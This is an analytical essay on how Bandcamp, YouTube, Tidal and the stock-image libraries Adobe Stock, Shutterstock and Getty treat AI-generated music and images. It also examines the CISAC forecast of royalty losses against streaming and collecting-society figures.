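Bandcamp announced on Reddit on 13 January 2026 that it was banning AI-generated music. Sellers may not use AI to imitate another artist or style, and they may not offer music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). The rule is broader than the article's headline suggests, because it also covers songs that are substantially but not wholly AI-generated.

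Someone who sang over a Suno backing track would probably break Bandcamp's rule but not Tidal's. Bandcamp's wording makes it harder for people to escape the ban by adding a little human work, but it leaves musicians to guess how much AI is "substantial". Ars Technica gives cleaning up audio and suggesting chord progressions as examples of minor assistance. It is less clear whether the ban covers a song by a guitarist who generates the drums. Tidal said in its summer policy that it acted only on wholly generated recordings because detectors were not yet reliable enough for it to go further. It plans to extend its rules to "substantially" generated recordings when detectors improve.

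Bandcamp asks users to report music they suspect is AI-generated, as Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026) notes. The law firm CMS says the company appears to rely on manual reports and review, and doubts this will work when 97% of people in the Deezer survey could not tell which tracks were generated. Those people could judge only by the sound, whereas Bandcamp users can also notice that a seller has released 30 albums in a month or that the band photographs look artificial. But someone who releases one generated album under a plausible name could easily escape notice, and a human musician with an unusual sound could attract false reports. TechRadar welcomed the ban as fitting for Bandcamp but expected it to be incredibly hard to enforce.

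Bandcamp has different incentives from a streaming service because it sells music directly and takes a cut of each sale. A generated album that nobody buys adds clutter but takes no money from other musicians. Ordinary streaming fraud would not work there. If the store keeps 15% of each sale, a fraudster who buys their own album for $10 gets back $8.50 and loses $1.50. Michael Smith, by contrast, could collect about $57 a month from a streaming account that might cost $12.

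Bandcamp therefore has less need of a ban to protect musicians from fraud, but it depends more on buyers' trust. Many people who pay $10 for an album they could stream elsewhere presumably want to support whoever made it. If they suspect that some sellers are using generators, they may hesitate to buy from unknown musicians, and Bandcamp would lose its cut of those sales. The ban costs it only the commission on generated music. A streaming subscriber, by contrast, pays the same monthly fee whether or not a playlist includes generated songs, and may never think about it.

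### YouTube's subscription pool

YouTube earns money from music through advertisements and subscriptions to YouTube Premium and YouTube Music. Waleed Diab, who oversees YouTube's business with record companies, says in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) that YouTube is excluding "tracks that are fully AI" from subscription payouts. He argues that money from music subscriptions should benefit the people who make the music.

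Diab's post covers only subscription revenue. He told Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, that fully generated songs could "potentially" still earn advertising revenue. The headline of Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) therefore overstates the change. Songs made with some help from AI keep both kinds of revenue, according to *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts* (Boles, 2026).

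An uploader's loss depends on how many of the plays are by subscribers. Suppose a generated song has 100,000 plays, 40,000 of them by subscribers. The subscribers' plays would have earned $160 at 0.4 cents each. The other 60,000 would earn $132 at the $2.20 per thousand views used earlier. The new rule would therefore cut the uploader's income from $292 to $132. (All of these numbers are invented.) Someone whose song cost two cents to generate would still make a profit.

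The subscription money stays in the pool for other rights holders. YouTube's rule fully offsets the loss from extra streams. If people leave generated rain sounds on overnight but otherwise listen as before, those plays no longer count toward royalties, so every musician's payment returns to its previous level.

Diverted streams are different. Recall the imaginary service with a monthly pool of $4,000 and a million streams, on which a pianist and a singer each had 10,000 streams. Listeners then switched 250,000 streams to generated music, and the pianist fell to 4,000:

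| Situation | Pianist | Singer | Uploaders of generated tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated music | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Generated tracks earn royalties | $16 | $40 | $1,000 |
| Generated tracks earn no royalties | $21 | $53 | $0 |
| Ban, and listeners return to their old habits | $40 | $40 | $0 |

When YouTube stops paying for the generated tracks, it divides the same $4,000 among 750,000 streams instead of a million. The singer, who had lost nothing, gains $13, while the pianist recovers only $5 of the $24 lost to generated music. This is because the money is shared in proportion to remaining streams, regardless of who lost listeners. A ban like Tidal's could help the pianist more, but only if people went back to the piano music instead of moving to another service.

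The sums are probably small. If generated songs made up 0.5% of listening on YouTube, the upper limit Apple gives for its own service, a musician who earned $1,000 from the subscription pool would get about $5 more. Universal, with around 35% of the recorded-music market, might gain about $1,750 for every $1 million in the pool. Its digital chief, Michael Nash, called the exclusion "a very meaningful step".

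### Why advertising is treated differently

Diab told Flynn that generated music "can't draw from the shared pool that pays human artists". The way the money is divided gives a reason to treat this pool differently from advertising revenue, since generated songs dilute the pool but not the advertising revenue from other people's ordinary videos. But they can divert viewers, and a pianist whose audience switches to generated piano videos loses advertising revenue too.

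YouTube also has a financial interest in treating subscription and advertising revenue differently. Changing how it divides a fixed subscription pool costs it nothing, but removing advertisements from generated songs would cost it its usual 45% share of their revenue. It could leave the advertisements on and keep all the money, but it would then be profiting from music it considered unfit to pay for.

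YouTube grew out of videos uploaded by its users, and Diab said it had not banned the songs partly because it was reluctant to exclude whole categories that might find an audience. Google, YouTube's parent company, also makes a music generator, Lyria. Diab said musicians who use Lyria or a rival for help should still earn money and appear in recommendations. YouTube has been recommending low-quality generated music less often, which also reduces the advertising income from it.

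The rule gives uploaders a reason to make their songs slightly less than fully generated. Singing a new three-minute vocal for each song would seriously hinder mass uploading, because at $15 an hour it would cost 75 cents a song, more than the 30 cents the average song earned in the earlier example. But an uploader could record one tambourine part and add it to thousands of songs for almost nothing. YouTube would then have to decide whether those songs still count as fully generated. On its August policy page, Tidal considered a track that is "99% AI-generated" and admitted that some partly generated music might go unlabelled.

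GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) distinguishes the payment rule from a voice-detection tool that YouTube announced the same day. The tool scans YouTube for AI imitations of participating singers, who can ask for a video's removal or leave it up. A fully generated song with an invented voice therefore loses its subscription royalties but can stay on YouTube, while a song that a person wrote and produced around a cloned voice can keep its royalties until the singer objects. Record companies can collect the money when YouTube's older Content ID system finds their recordings in other people's videos, but singers cannot yet do the same for imitations of their voices.

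### Keeping generated songs off the charts

The major record companies have also asked for AI-generated songs to be barred from music charts around the world (Tate, *Major Labels Call For AI Slop Songs To Be Banned*, 29 July 2026). Their own artists compete for chart places, which pay no royalties themselves but can bring press coverage, radio play and new listeners.

Such a rule would be much easier to apply fairly than Tidal's ban. Even a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag only about one song a week on a weekly chart of 100, and the compilers could ask that artist for the original recording files before deciding. Billboard already checks the songs in its charts with Deezer's detector. The rule would mainly affect the few AI acts with a large audience. It would barely affect mass uploaders, because nearly all of their songs are too obscure to chart.

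"Slop" is a questionable description of those acts, at least if their listeners are real. A chart that left them out would reflect what people play less accurately, though it might better serve readers who use charts to find human musicians. The compilers would also have to decide whether to include a hit that a person wrote and sang over generated instruments, which Tidal would accept and Bandcamp probably would not.

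## The CISAC forecast of lost income for musicians

Deezer's press releases regularly cite a forecast that generative AI will put nearly a quarter of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, as much as €4 billion a year. The forecast comes from *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* (2024), which CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, commissioned from the consulting firm PMP Strategy. These societies, such as Sacem in France and GEMA in Germany, collect royalties for songwriters, composers and their publishers.

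For music, PMP Strategy counted only the money these societies collect. The €4 billion therefore leaves out what singers and record companies earn from recordings and the fees composers receive for commissioned pieces.

CISAC had a case to make with the study, which it says it commissioned "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies." When it published the results in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), it called on policy makers to safeguard creators' rights.

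### How PMP Strategy reached €4 billion

The firm first estimated what songwriters and composers would earn without generative AI: about €10 billion in 2023, rising to €16 billion in 2028. It then estimated how much of each kind of royalty they would lose to generated music by 2028:

| Royalties from | Loss in 2028 | Where generated music replaces human work |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 30% | Social media videos, streamed films, mood playlists, games |
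| TV and radio | 22% | Background music in cheaper programmes |
| Concerts and background music | 22% | Shops, malls and restaurants |
| CDs and video | 21% | Video games |

Together these losses come to 24% of the €16 billion, or about €4 billion. The percentages are PMP Strategy's judgements, based on interviews and workshops with the societies and industry experts. CISAC's own team helped to validate the assumptions.

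An earlier study by the consultancy Goldmedia for GEMA and Sacem reached a similar result, with 27% of revenue at risk and a cumulative loss of €2.7 billion by 2028, according to GEMA. This only weakly supports the CISAC forecast, because authors' societies commissioned both studies, which relied partly on industry opinion.

PMP Strategy also projected that the market for fully generated music would reach €16 billion in 2028, coincidentally the same as songwriters' expected revenue. About €10 billion of it would come from ordinary streaming services, where generated music would account for about 20% of revenue, up from 1% in 2023. Another €5 billion would come from businesses that need music for programmes, advertisements, social media or shops, a market in which generated music would have a 57% share. New services built around generators would bring in the remaining €1 billion.

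The €4 billion is the loss for 2028 alone, and it is included in the study's cumulative loss of €10 billion over five years. With a 24% loss, songwriters would receive €12 billion in 2028 instead of €16 billion. The €12 billion would still be €2 billion more than the study's figure for 2023.

CISAC has since used a larger figure. Music Week's *CISAC* reports the organisation's warning that unlicensed AI could divert up to 25% of creators' royalties, "equivalent to €8.5 billion annually". A quarter of everything the societies collected in 2025 is less than €4 billion, so the larger figure probably adds the study's forecast for film and television, where PMP Strategy also counted fees that never pass through a society.

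Less than a quarter of the €4 billion comes from music streaming. PMP Strategy expected songwriters' share of streaming revenue to fall from 8.2% to 6.4%, while new AI services enlarged the market from €55.6 billion to €57 billion:

**streaming loss = 8.2% × €55.6 billion − 6.4% × €57 billion ≈ €0.9 billion**

The other €3 billion would come mostly from social media, television, shops and games, so figures from Deezer or Apple Music are useful for testing only the smaller part of the forecast.

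### Streaming has fallen well short of the forecast

PMP Strategy put generated music at about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 and about 20% in 2028. It did not give a share for 2026, but growth at a constant rate would make it about 8%. The study's figures for songwriters' income imply more than 8%, because songwriters' share of revenue in 2026 falls from 8.2% to 7.2%, a loss of about 12%.

The measured shares are much lower. AI-generated music accounts for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, most of them fraudulent, and less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music. Even Deezer's upper figure is less than half the lowest estimate for 2026. Deezer's October release gives its own 1–3% and the CISAC forecast in the notes at the end, and Wendel does not comment on the gap.

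If the streaming market grows as PMP Strategy expected, it will be worth about €47 billion in 2026, and songwriters' 8.2% share will be about €3.9 billion. Losing 3% of that would cost them about €115 million, and losing 0.5% would cost them about €20 million. The study implies a much larger loss of roughly €470 million for the year.

Generated music could still reach the 20% forecast for 2028, but its share would have to grow nearly sevenfold in two years from Deezer's 3%, or fortyfold from Apple's 0.5%.

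The forecast's other assumptions have had mixed results:

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Generators improve quickly | 97% of people failed Deezer's listening test | Held |
| About 8–12% of streaming revenue in 2026 | 1–3% of streams on Deezer, under 0.5% of listening on Apple Music | Failed |
| Streaming services put generated tracks in mood playlists | Deezer and Spotify generally keep them out of recommendations | Mostly failed |
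| Payment rules stay the same | Tidal and YouTube have ended subscription payouts for fully generated tracks | Failed |
| The streaming market grows by nearly 10% a year | A later forecast expects 7% | Probably too high |
| 57% of music for businesses in 2028 | Mainly surveys of buyers and musicians | Cannot yet be judged |

The 7% forecast comes from Futuresource Consulting, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. Under that forecast, the streaming market would be about €53 billion in 2028 instead of €57 billion, and the expected loss would be only slightly smaller.

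PMP Strategy presented the 24% as what could happen "under current conditions", and the services' new rules are one reason those conditions no longer apply. Licensing is another. The distributor RouteNote notes that Udio has signed deals with Universal, Warner and Merlin, which represents independent labels. French authors' societies may follow. An official oversight body has recommended that seven French societies, including Sacem, agree on principles for their first AI licences, according to Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?*

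Courts may strengthen the societies' position. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports a ruling against an AI company that had copied protected material to build its training data. Thomson Reuters brought that case, which did not involve a music generator, so the ruling does not settle the suits against Suno. Licence fees could offset some of the forecast loss, though songwriters do not necessarily receive money from a deal with a record company.

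### Why businesses may switch first

Composers write production music in advance for a library, which licenses it to makers of advertisements, videos and television programmes. Buyers often need two minutes of unobtrusive music and do not care who wrote it. An editor who generates the track with AI instead saves the licence fee, and the composer may also lose the royalties that a collecting society would have paid for each broadcast of the programme.

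A streaming subscriber pays a flat fee, so switching to generated music saves them nothing. Streaming listeners also have to be won over one at a time, while a chain of shops can replace the music in all its branches with a single decision. If the new music includes no songs that a collecting society represents, the chain may no longer need that society's licence.

PMP Strategy expected generated music to do best on playlists for a mood or an activity, such as studying or drinking coffee, because people listen to them passively. In 2024, these made up 41 of Spotify's 100 most-followed playlists. PMP Strategy quoted a technology company's view that streaming services could raise their margins by filling such playlists with royalty-free tracks. That could work if a service owned the tracks or paid less than usual for them, because it would keep some of the money that other musicians would otherwise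 have earned from those streams.

Lost commissions are the hardest losses to see. Suppose an advertising agency used to pay a composer €2,000 for a jingle and now generates it with AI. At 0.4 cents a stream, the composer would need 500,000 streams to make up the fee. The loss would not appear in any streaming figures, or in the €4 billion forecast, because PMP Strategy left commission fees for music out of its calculation.

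Film and television may adopt AI music more slowly than advertising. Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) describes contractual and insurance problems for music supervisors, the people who choose and license music for productions. A producer who has to guarantee the rights to everything in a film may prefer to pay a human composer, while someone making a 20-second video for a restaurant's social media page probably won't worry about insurance.

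### What the collecting societies' accounts show

The societies' income kept growing in 2025, when they collected a record €15.5 billion for all kinds of creative work, up 11.3%, according to *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026). But about 52% of the increase came from a new member, the MLC, whose US digital royalties CISAC (2025) had not counted.

This matters most for digital music royalties, which rose 27.9% to €6.57 billion. Without the MLC, they would have risen about 12%, assuming all its income was digital. That is slightly more than the 10.8% in CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025) for the year before. Digital royalties therefore show no sign of a slowdown, though they might have grown faster without generated music.

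Royalties from television and radio fell by about 3%, to €3.31 billion. PMP Strategy predicted a fall, but it may have causes other than AI, such as broadcasters losing audiences and advertising to online services. GEMA reported a decline in the advertising market in 2025, but its growth in live and online music more than offset this.

Royalties from concerts and background music rose 7.7%, to €3.87 billion. Schlinger gives only a combined figure, so background music royalties could have fallen while concert royalties rose. For example, if concerts had brought in €2.4 billion and background music €1.2 billion the year before (invented figures), a 15% rise in concert royalties and a 7% fall in background music royalties would produce the same overall growth.

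The societies' income totals can also include royalties on AI-generated songs. Michael Smith, for example, collected songwriters' royalties on his generated songs through the MLC. If many others did the same, the societies could report record income while human songwriters earned less.

### Surveys of buyers and musicians

Berklee College of Music surveyed 1,003 US video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors about how they find and use music in videos. The report, *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync*, names Adobe, which sells video-editing software, as its partner. Berklee found that social platforms had overtaken traditional music libraries as the main source of music for video, and that more creators were using AI. Libraries may therefore be losing business, but much of it could be going to human-made songs in the platforms' own catalogues.

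Another survey suggests that some buyers still care about a track's origin. Cyanite, which sells software for tagging music catalogues, worked with MediaTracks and Marmoset on the survey, which asked 144 people about music licensing. Licensing teams wanted to know whether a track was human-made or AI-generated. The sample is small, and people who deal with licensing companies are probably more willing than most to pay for music made by humans.

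Surveys of musicians mostly measure how worried they are. *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (Complete Music Update, January 2026) reported that just under 80% of British music creators surveyed by PRS for Music, a collecting society, were concerned about competition from AI-generated music. In a study by the musicians' association ISM, 73% of musicians said unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to make a living. Both organisations were pressing the government to act.

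The ISM study, *Brave New World?*, draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators in several arts, according to a piece of the same title by Valerie Vaz MP. Nearly a third of the illustrators in the study had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI, The Independent reports. Composers of advertising music do similar work for similar clients, so they may be losing commissions too, but the 73% figure for musicians concerns a threat and doesn't measure how many have lost work.

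In the autumn of 2023, before the current generators existed, Goldmedia surveyed 15,073 members of GEMA and Sacem, and 71% believed they would lose income because of AI. The societies' total income has grown since then, but some members could still have lost a large amount.

### How much harm the listening figures could miss

Generated music's low share of listening suggests that it has so far cost songwriters little on streaming services. Detectors miss some tracks, and the leaked record-company audit found unlabelled AI acts with millions of plays. But if the true share on Deezer were 8%, its detector would have to be missing more than 60% of generated streams, counting those from bots. That seems unlikely, especially as Apple's separate count is even lower than Deezer's.

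Whether listening will stay low is harder to predict. Most people already can't tell generated music from human-made music, so better sound alone may not change much. Deezer and Spotify limit how often listeners come across generated music, so the current shares reflect the services' rules as well as demand. If a large service began recommending generated tracks freely, their share of listening could rise quickly, particularly in mood playlists.

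There is too little evidence on production music and commissions to support either the forecast or the view that little has changed. The societies could help by publishing figures for background music separately from those for concerts. It would also be more useful to survey composers about how many commissions they had in 2023 and in 2026, and what each one paid, than to ask them again whether they feel threatened.

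## Adobe Stock, Shutterstock and Getty Images: three rules for generated images

Stock photographers work much like composers of production music. They take pictures without a client and place them in a library, where an advertiser or web designer may license one months later. Three of the largest libraries have different rules for generated pictures. Adobe Stock accepts them from contributors who label them, and Getty Images refuses them. Shutterstock also refuses them from contributors but licenses images from its own generator.

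### How a stock picture finds a buyer

A contributor uploads a picture with a title and keywords. The library checks it for faults and legal problems, such as a recognisable face without a signed release, before adding it to the catalogue. Buyers search by keyword and pay for single pictures, a pack of credits or a subscription. Some subscribe to design software from Adobe or Canva that includes stock pictures at little or no extra cost.

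Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) surveyed Getty's and Shutterstock's customers when the two companies planned to merge. According to the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), 77% used more than one supplier, mostly to have more pictures to choose from. Only 9% gave price as their main reason for choosing a supplier.

Buyers like a wide choice but look at few of the pictures, so which ones sell depends largely on the order of the search results. Suppose 10,000 pictures match "doctor with patient", the order is random, and a buyer looks at the first 100. Each picture then has a 1% chance of being seen. If contributors add 10,000 generated pictures, that chance falls to 0.5%. Photographers as a group lose sales only when buyers choose a generated picture or give up looking. A new photograph would be even less likely to be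 seen if the library ranked pictures partly by past sales.

A buyer who filters out the generated pictures brings the chance back to 1%, provided that contributors have labelled them.

### Who may submit generated images

Getty announced its ban on generated images in September 2022 and said it would remove those it had already accepted. The company's reasons, quoted in Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*, were that it was unclear who held the copyright in a generator's output and that questions about the pictures used in training were unresolved. Contributors could still edit their work in Photoshop. Adobe then built its own image generator, Firefly, into its design software. PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023) reports that Getty told contributors the ban also covered images made with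 Firefly.

Adobe Stock began accepting generated images in December 2022, according to CineD's *AI Flood on Adobe Stock* (2025).

In its *Content Policy Updates*, Shutterstock gives two reasons for refusing generated images from contributors. It says that no individual can own a generated image, because generators draw on the work of many artists. It also says that it usually cannot tell which model made an image, so it cannot make sure that the artists behind the training data were paid. Shutterstock licensed the data for its own generator and pays contributors for it, so the argument about payment fits its business fairly well, but the argument about ownership is harder to reconcile with selling generated images at all.

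Shutterstock's catalogue does contain generated images. When a customer makes one with its generator, Shutterstock adds the result to the collection for other customers to license. Getty also sells a generator, which it trained only on licensed pictures, according to Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery*. The main difference between the two companies is therefore in what other customers can find in the library:

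| Library | Generated images from contributors | Own generator | Generated images in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | Accepted with a label | Yes | Yes, from contributors |
| Shutterstock | Refused | Yes | Yes, from customers using its generator |
| Getty's iStock | Refused | Yes | None, it promises |

iStock is Getty's cheaper brand, aimed at small businesses. Juniper (2026), in *"Always AI-free" says iStock*, points out that it promises a library made entirely by humans and then encourages customers to change the pictures with AI. The promise is still useful to a buyer who wants to start from a real photograph.

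Both bans also benefit the companies commercially, because a customer who wants a generated picture has to make it with the company's own tool or, at Shutterstock, license one that another customer made. The bans also give contributors a reason to pass off generated pictures as photographs, just as Spotify's rules give the owners of AI personas a reason to stay silent.

Smaller libraries differ on generated work. Pond5, a video library that Shutterstock owns, also refuses it from contributors. MotionElements' *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts* allows it, but only in a separate account from a contributor's other work. Separate accounts let a library count or limit generated work, but it still has to catch contributors who use the wrong one.

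### Nearly half of Adobe Stock

The best-known figures for Adobe Stock come from Robert Kneschke, a photographer who writes a German blog about the stock-image business. He used the filter for generated images on Adobe's search page to count the images with and without that label, and repeated the count over two years. The calculated figures in this table are based on his counts and shares. The one for May 2024 also depends on the assumption that the number of images without the label was between its 2023 and 2025 levels.

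| Date | Labelled as generated | All other images | Catalogue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | about 332 million (calculated) | 2.5% |
| May 2024 | about 60 million (calculated) | about 337 million (assumed) | 15% |
| April 2025 | 313 million | 342 million | 47.85% |

PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) gives the counts for 2023 and 2025, and Shotkit's *Is AI replacing stock photos* gives the share for May 2024.

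In about two years, Adobe Stock's catalogue gained over 300 million generated images and only about 10 million others. The second number is probably between 4 and 17 million, because the 2023 share is rounded. It may be low because photographers uploaded less or switched to generators, and Adobe may also have rejected more of their work or deleted old pictures. On Deezer, by contrast, deliveries of other music stayed about the same while generated tracks multiplied.

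According to Kneschke, Adobe accepted more than 29 million generated images a month in January and February 2025. That is nearly a million a day, about eleven times the number of generated tracks Deezer receives daily. PetaPixel says contributors uploaded the 300 million images in three years, but Adobe had been accepting labelled images for only 28 months.

The count depends on contributors labelling their images honestly, because the filter finds only labelled images. If just over 4% of the 342 million "other" images were generated, the true share would already have been half. The label also covers some AI-assisted work. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require photographers to label a photograph as generated if they use a generative tool to recolour its main subject. Counting such pictures inflates the measured share of fully AI-generated images, and it is unclear whether this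 error is larger than the one from unlabelled images.

Adobe disputed Kneschke's percentage but did not offer another in the statement that PetaPixel quotes. In October 2025, a volunteer on Adobe's forum again put the generated share at about 48%, with more than 434 million assets left after generated ones were filtered out (*Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025)), which would mean about 400 million generated assets. "Assets" may include videos and other files as well as images, which would explain why the remainder is so much larger than Kneschke's 342 million. The two figures therefore don't show whether the share had stopped growing. In April 2026, a contributor complaining on the forum was still citing the share from early 2025.

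A minority of contributors seems to have driven the growth at first. Stock Performer (2023), a service that tracks contributors' sales, found that about 13% of its customers who uploaded to Adobe Stock were uploading generated images.

CGTrader, a marketplace that sells 3D models for games and animations, has published figures for both uploads and sales. One in six new uploads is AI-generated, but AI-generated models bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue, according to 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*. CGTrader concludes that buyers are rejecting them. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because revenue includes sales of older human-made models, which have had years to attract buyers.

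### Adobe's limits on contributors

The flood of images slowed Adobe's reviews. Kneschke reported that contributors who had once waited a few days for a decision sometimes waited more than two months. In early 2025, many contributors also had more images rejected, usually because Adobe judged that it already had similar ones. One forum user's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 20% or less.

On 20 May 2025 Adobe (2025) announced limits on how many files a contributor could submit each week and how many they could have waiting for review. Adobe did not publish the numbers, but according to Kneschke it told contributors by email that the limits depended on past acceptance rates, sales and other factors. A reply in *Image upload limits* explains that contributors usually discover their limit when the "Submit" button turns grey.

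In the earlier music example, an uploader could get around an upload limit by opening more accounts. That helps a mass uploader less at Adobe, which bases the limit on an account's record. A new account has no sales, and contributors report that new accounts get low limits. But this also affects photographers who have just joined. One newcomer called the limits unfair because established contributors could still have more than 2,000 files under review.

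Others welcomed the change. A contributor who mostly makes vector drawings had 70 files accepted and one rejected a week after the announcement, and approved of the limits. In November 2025 another tried to upload about 2,000 images but hit the limit after 300 to 400 (*Unable to Upload or submit More Than 30–40 Images at a Time* (2025)). By February 2026 one user was thanking Adobe for easier limits. But in April a contributor reported that Adobe was rejecting almost everything they submitted, often as too similar to existing pictures (*Massive spike in "Illustrative Editorial" & "Similar Content" rejections?* (2026)). These scattered reports come from people with a reason to post, so they don't show how the average contributor fared.

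In October 2025 a new contributor on the forum had 306 accepted images, about 200 rejections and six sales. At Adobe's minimum of 33 cents a sale, those sales would have earned $1.98. Generating all 506 images at two cents each would have cost about $10. More sales may follow, because a stock picture can sell for years. But rejections matter when each accepted picture earns so little, since a mass uploader pays to generate the rejected images too.

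### Labels, titles and filters

Adobe last updated its guidelines for generated work on 11 June 2026. Contributors must tick a box marked "Created using generative AI tools" and another confirming that any realistic people or property are fictional. If a picture portrays an identifiable person, the contributor needs that person's signed permission.

Adobe requires the label when a generative tool has added or changed the main subject. A contributor who adds a dog to a beach photograph must label the image, but doesn't have to if they only remove a stranger or extend the sky. This avoids the problem Meta had when its label covered lightly retouched photographs. However, a fully generated beach scene still gets the same label as a real beach photograph with a generated dog.

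Adobe's *Content Policy* bars contributors from using the names of artists, real people or fictional characters in prompts, titles or keywords. It also bars phrases such as "in the style of" or "inspired by" followed by an artist's name. Adobe can check titles and keywords automatically, but it usually cannot see prompts entered in another company's generator.

Contributors also may not submit several versions from one prompt. This rule is aimed at the easiest way to fill a library, which is to rerun a prompt and upload every result. Adobe can remove images that break its rules or close the contributor's account. Its similarity check also affects photographers, who often take many pictures of one subject. An experienced forum volunteer said that Adobe had deleted unique images of theirs, and advised spreading the submission of a series over several days.

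Adobe's *Generative AI photo submission guidelines*, updated on 2 September 2026, tell contributors to check for impossible anatomy, inconsistent lighting and unrealistic proportions. These checks improve the pictures but also make those that pass harder to recognise as generated.

In 2023 Adobe classified all generated images as illustrations, according to Stock Performer, so buyers who searched only for photographs should not have seen them. Contributors now file a generated image under "Photos" if it looks like a photograph. Buyers who want real photographs therefore depend on the separate filter.

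That filter lets some generated images through. A designer quoted in PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites 'Unusable'* (2025) had turned it on and still downloaded drawings with the unfinished edges typical of generated art. In March 2026, another Adobe customer complained that most of the illustrations they saw with the filter on were generated and hard to edit.

Around January 2025, Adobe hid generated images by default for some customers, in what it described as a test (Adobe). One contributor of generated images thought the feature made sense but worried about their sales. Hiding images by default affects far more searches than an optional filter, because many buyers never open the filter menu. It would also give contributors a stronger reason to leave their generated images unlabelled, since labelled ones would disappear from most searches.

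### Generated pictures sold as news

A misleading stock picture can do more damage when it appears to show a real event. During the war in Gaza, Adobe Stock sold a generated image of ruined buildings with a title that placed them in Gaza and described them as "Affected by war." An editor who trusted the title could have published the image as a photograph of real ruins. Belshaw's *AI generated images in a time of war* reproduces the listing and discusses a VICE report on such images.

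Adobe's spokesperson pointed VICE to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes metadata that records how a file was made. Belshaw objected that this left buyers to deal with the problem, and that people who wanted to spread disinformation would find a way around it. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Image Generation Statistics 2026* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute estimate, given without a method, that fewer than 1% of news images and videos carry this metadata, so readers can infer almost nothing from its absence.

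Adobe's rules now prohibit prompts, titles and keywords that imply a generated image shows "an actual newsworthy event." This should make generated images harder to find by searching for Gaza, and harder to buy by mistake. But the rule does less to prevent deliberate deception, because a contributor can still sell an image of ruins as "bombed apartment buildings" and a buyer can add the false location later.

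Unlabelled generated material still causes problems for honest buyers. A documentary maker downloaded ten clips from Adobe Stock, noticed during editing that at least three were generated, and wrote that they "very nearly went into the final cuts" (*Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*). Ten clips chosen by one customer are too few to estimate how much of the library is mislabelled. Replacing a clip costs much more after a broadcaster has shown it as real footage than before the film is finished.

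In February 2026 another customer, who had to tell the public when an image was AI-generated, said they had to guess because so many images on Adobe Stock had the wrong label.

Getty Images has stricter rules for the news, sport and entertainment pictures that it sells separately from stock. It bans AI editing tools for these pictures, except for ordinary retouching of staged portraits. This gives news editors a clear promise to rely on, although a contributor could break the rule without Getty noticing.

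### Payments for training images

Adobe and Shutterstock also pay some contributors when their pictures are used to train a generator. In September 2024 Adobe announced its second Firefly bonus, which is paid on top of contributors' usual 33% royalty (Adobe, 2024).

Shutterstock set up its Contributor Fund in October 2022 and made the first payments from data deals before the end of that year. The fund pays contributors when Shutterstock licenses their work to a company such as OpenAI for training, and when customers license images from Shutterstock's image generator. If a customer instead uses AI to edit a particular photograph, the photographer receives the whole royalty for that picture, and Shutterstock does not add the edited version to its library.

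Most contributors appear to have received small amounts. Shutterstock may have paid out just over $4 million from the fund, according to an estimate in PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million*. The company has since said it works with more than 2 million creators. Split equally among them, $4 million would be about $2 each. Actual payments would vary widely because some contributors have many more pictures in the library than others.

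Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, according to a Bloomberg figure that EliteContentMarketer repeats. The estimated payments to contributors equal only 4% of that, but their actual share may be higher, because the estimate may cover an earlier period and the fund has presumably paid out more since. Still, a few dollars from training would not make up for a photographer's loss of even one regular customer to an image generator.

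### Falling sales under different rules

Shutterstock's sales have fallen even though it refuses generated images from contributors. Its revenue from content, mainly licences and subscriptions, fell 12% from a year earlier to $178.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Shutterstock, 2026). In the second quarter it fell 17% to $165.7 million (Shutterstock, 2026). The company mainly blamed difficulty in attracting new customers.

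Over the half-year, content revenue was about $59 million lower than in 2025. If contributors normally receive 15% to 40% of content revenue, they lost roughly $9 million to $24 million in royalties. This estimate is rough because some of Shutterstock's brands sell unlimited downloads and may pay contributors differently.

Selling data had helped offset weak licensing. Shutterstock (2026) credited its data, distribution and services business with driving 6% growth in total revenue in 2025, but that business also shrank by about 28% in the first half of 2026. Its revenue varies widely between quarters, from $21 million in the first to $56.1 million in the second.

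Adobe accepts generated images, and its stock business has also declined. David Wadhwani, one of its presidents, told investors in early 2026 that the traditional stock business "saw a steeper decline than we expected" (Pieter12, in *Adobe's AI tool is destroying its own stock photo business*). According to the post, Firefly caused the decline. Adobe can afford the loss better than Shutterstock can, because it still earns money if a former stock customer pays for Firefly or its design software. A photographer who loses that customer receives nothing from the new subscription, except perhaps a training bonus.

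Getty did better in 2025. Getty Images (2026) reported record revenue of $981.3 million, up 4.5%. Its news and sports business probably helped, because AI image generators cannot photograph real events. By the second quarter of 2026, however, Getty Images (2026) was reporting "headwinds" at iStock, its brand that promises human-made pictures.

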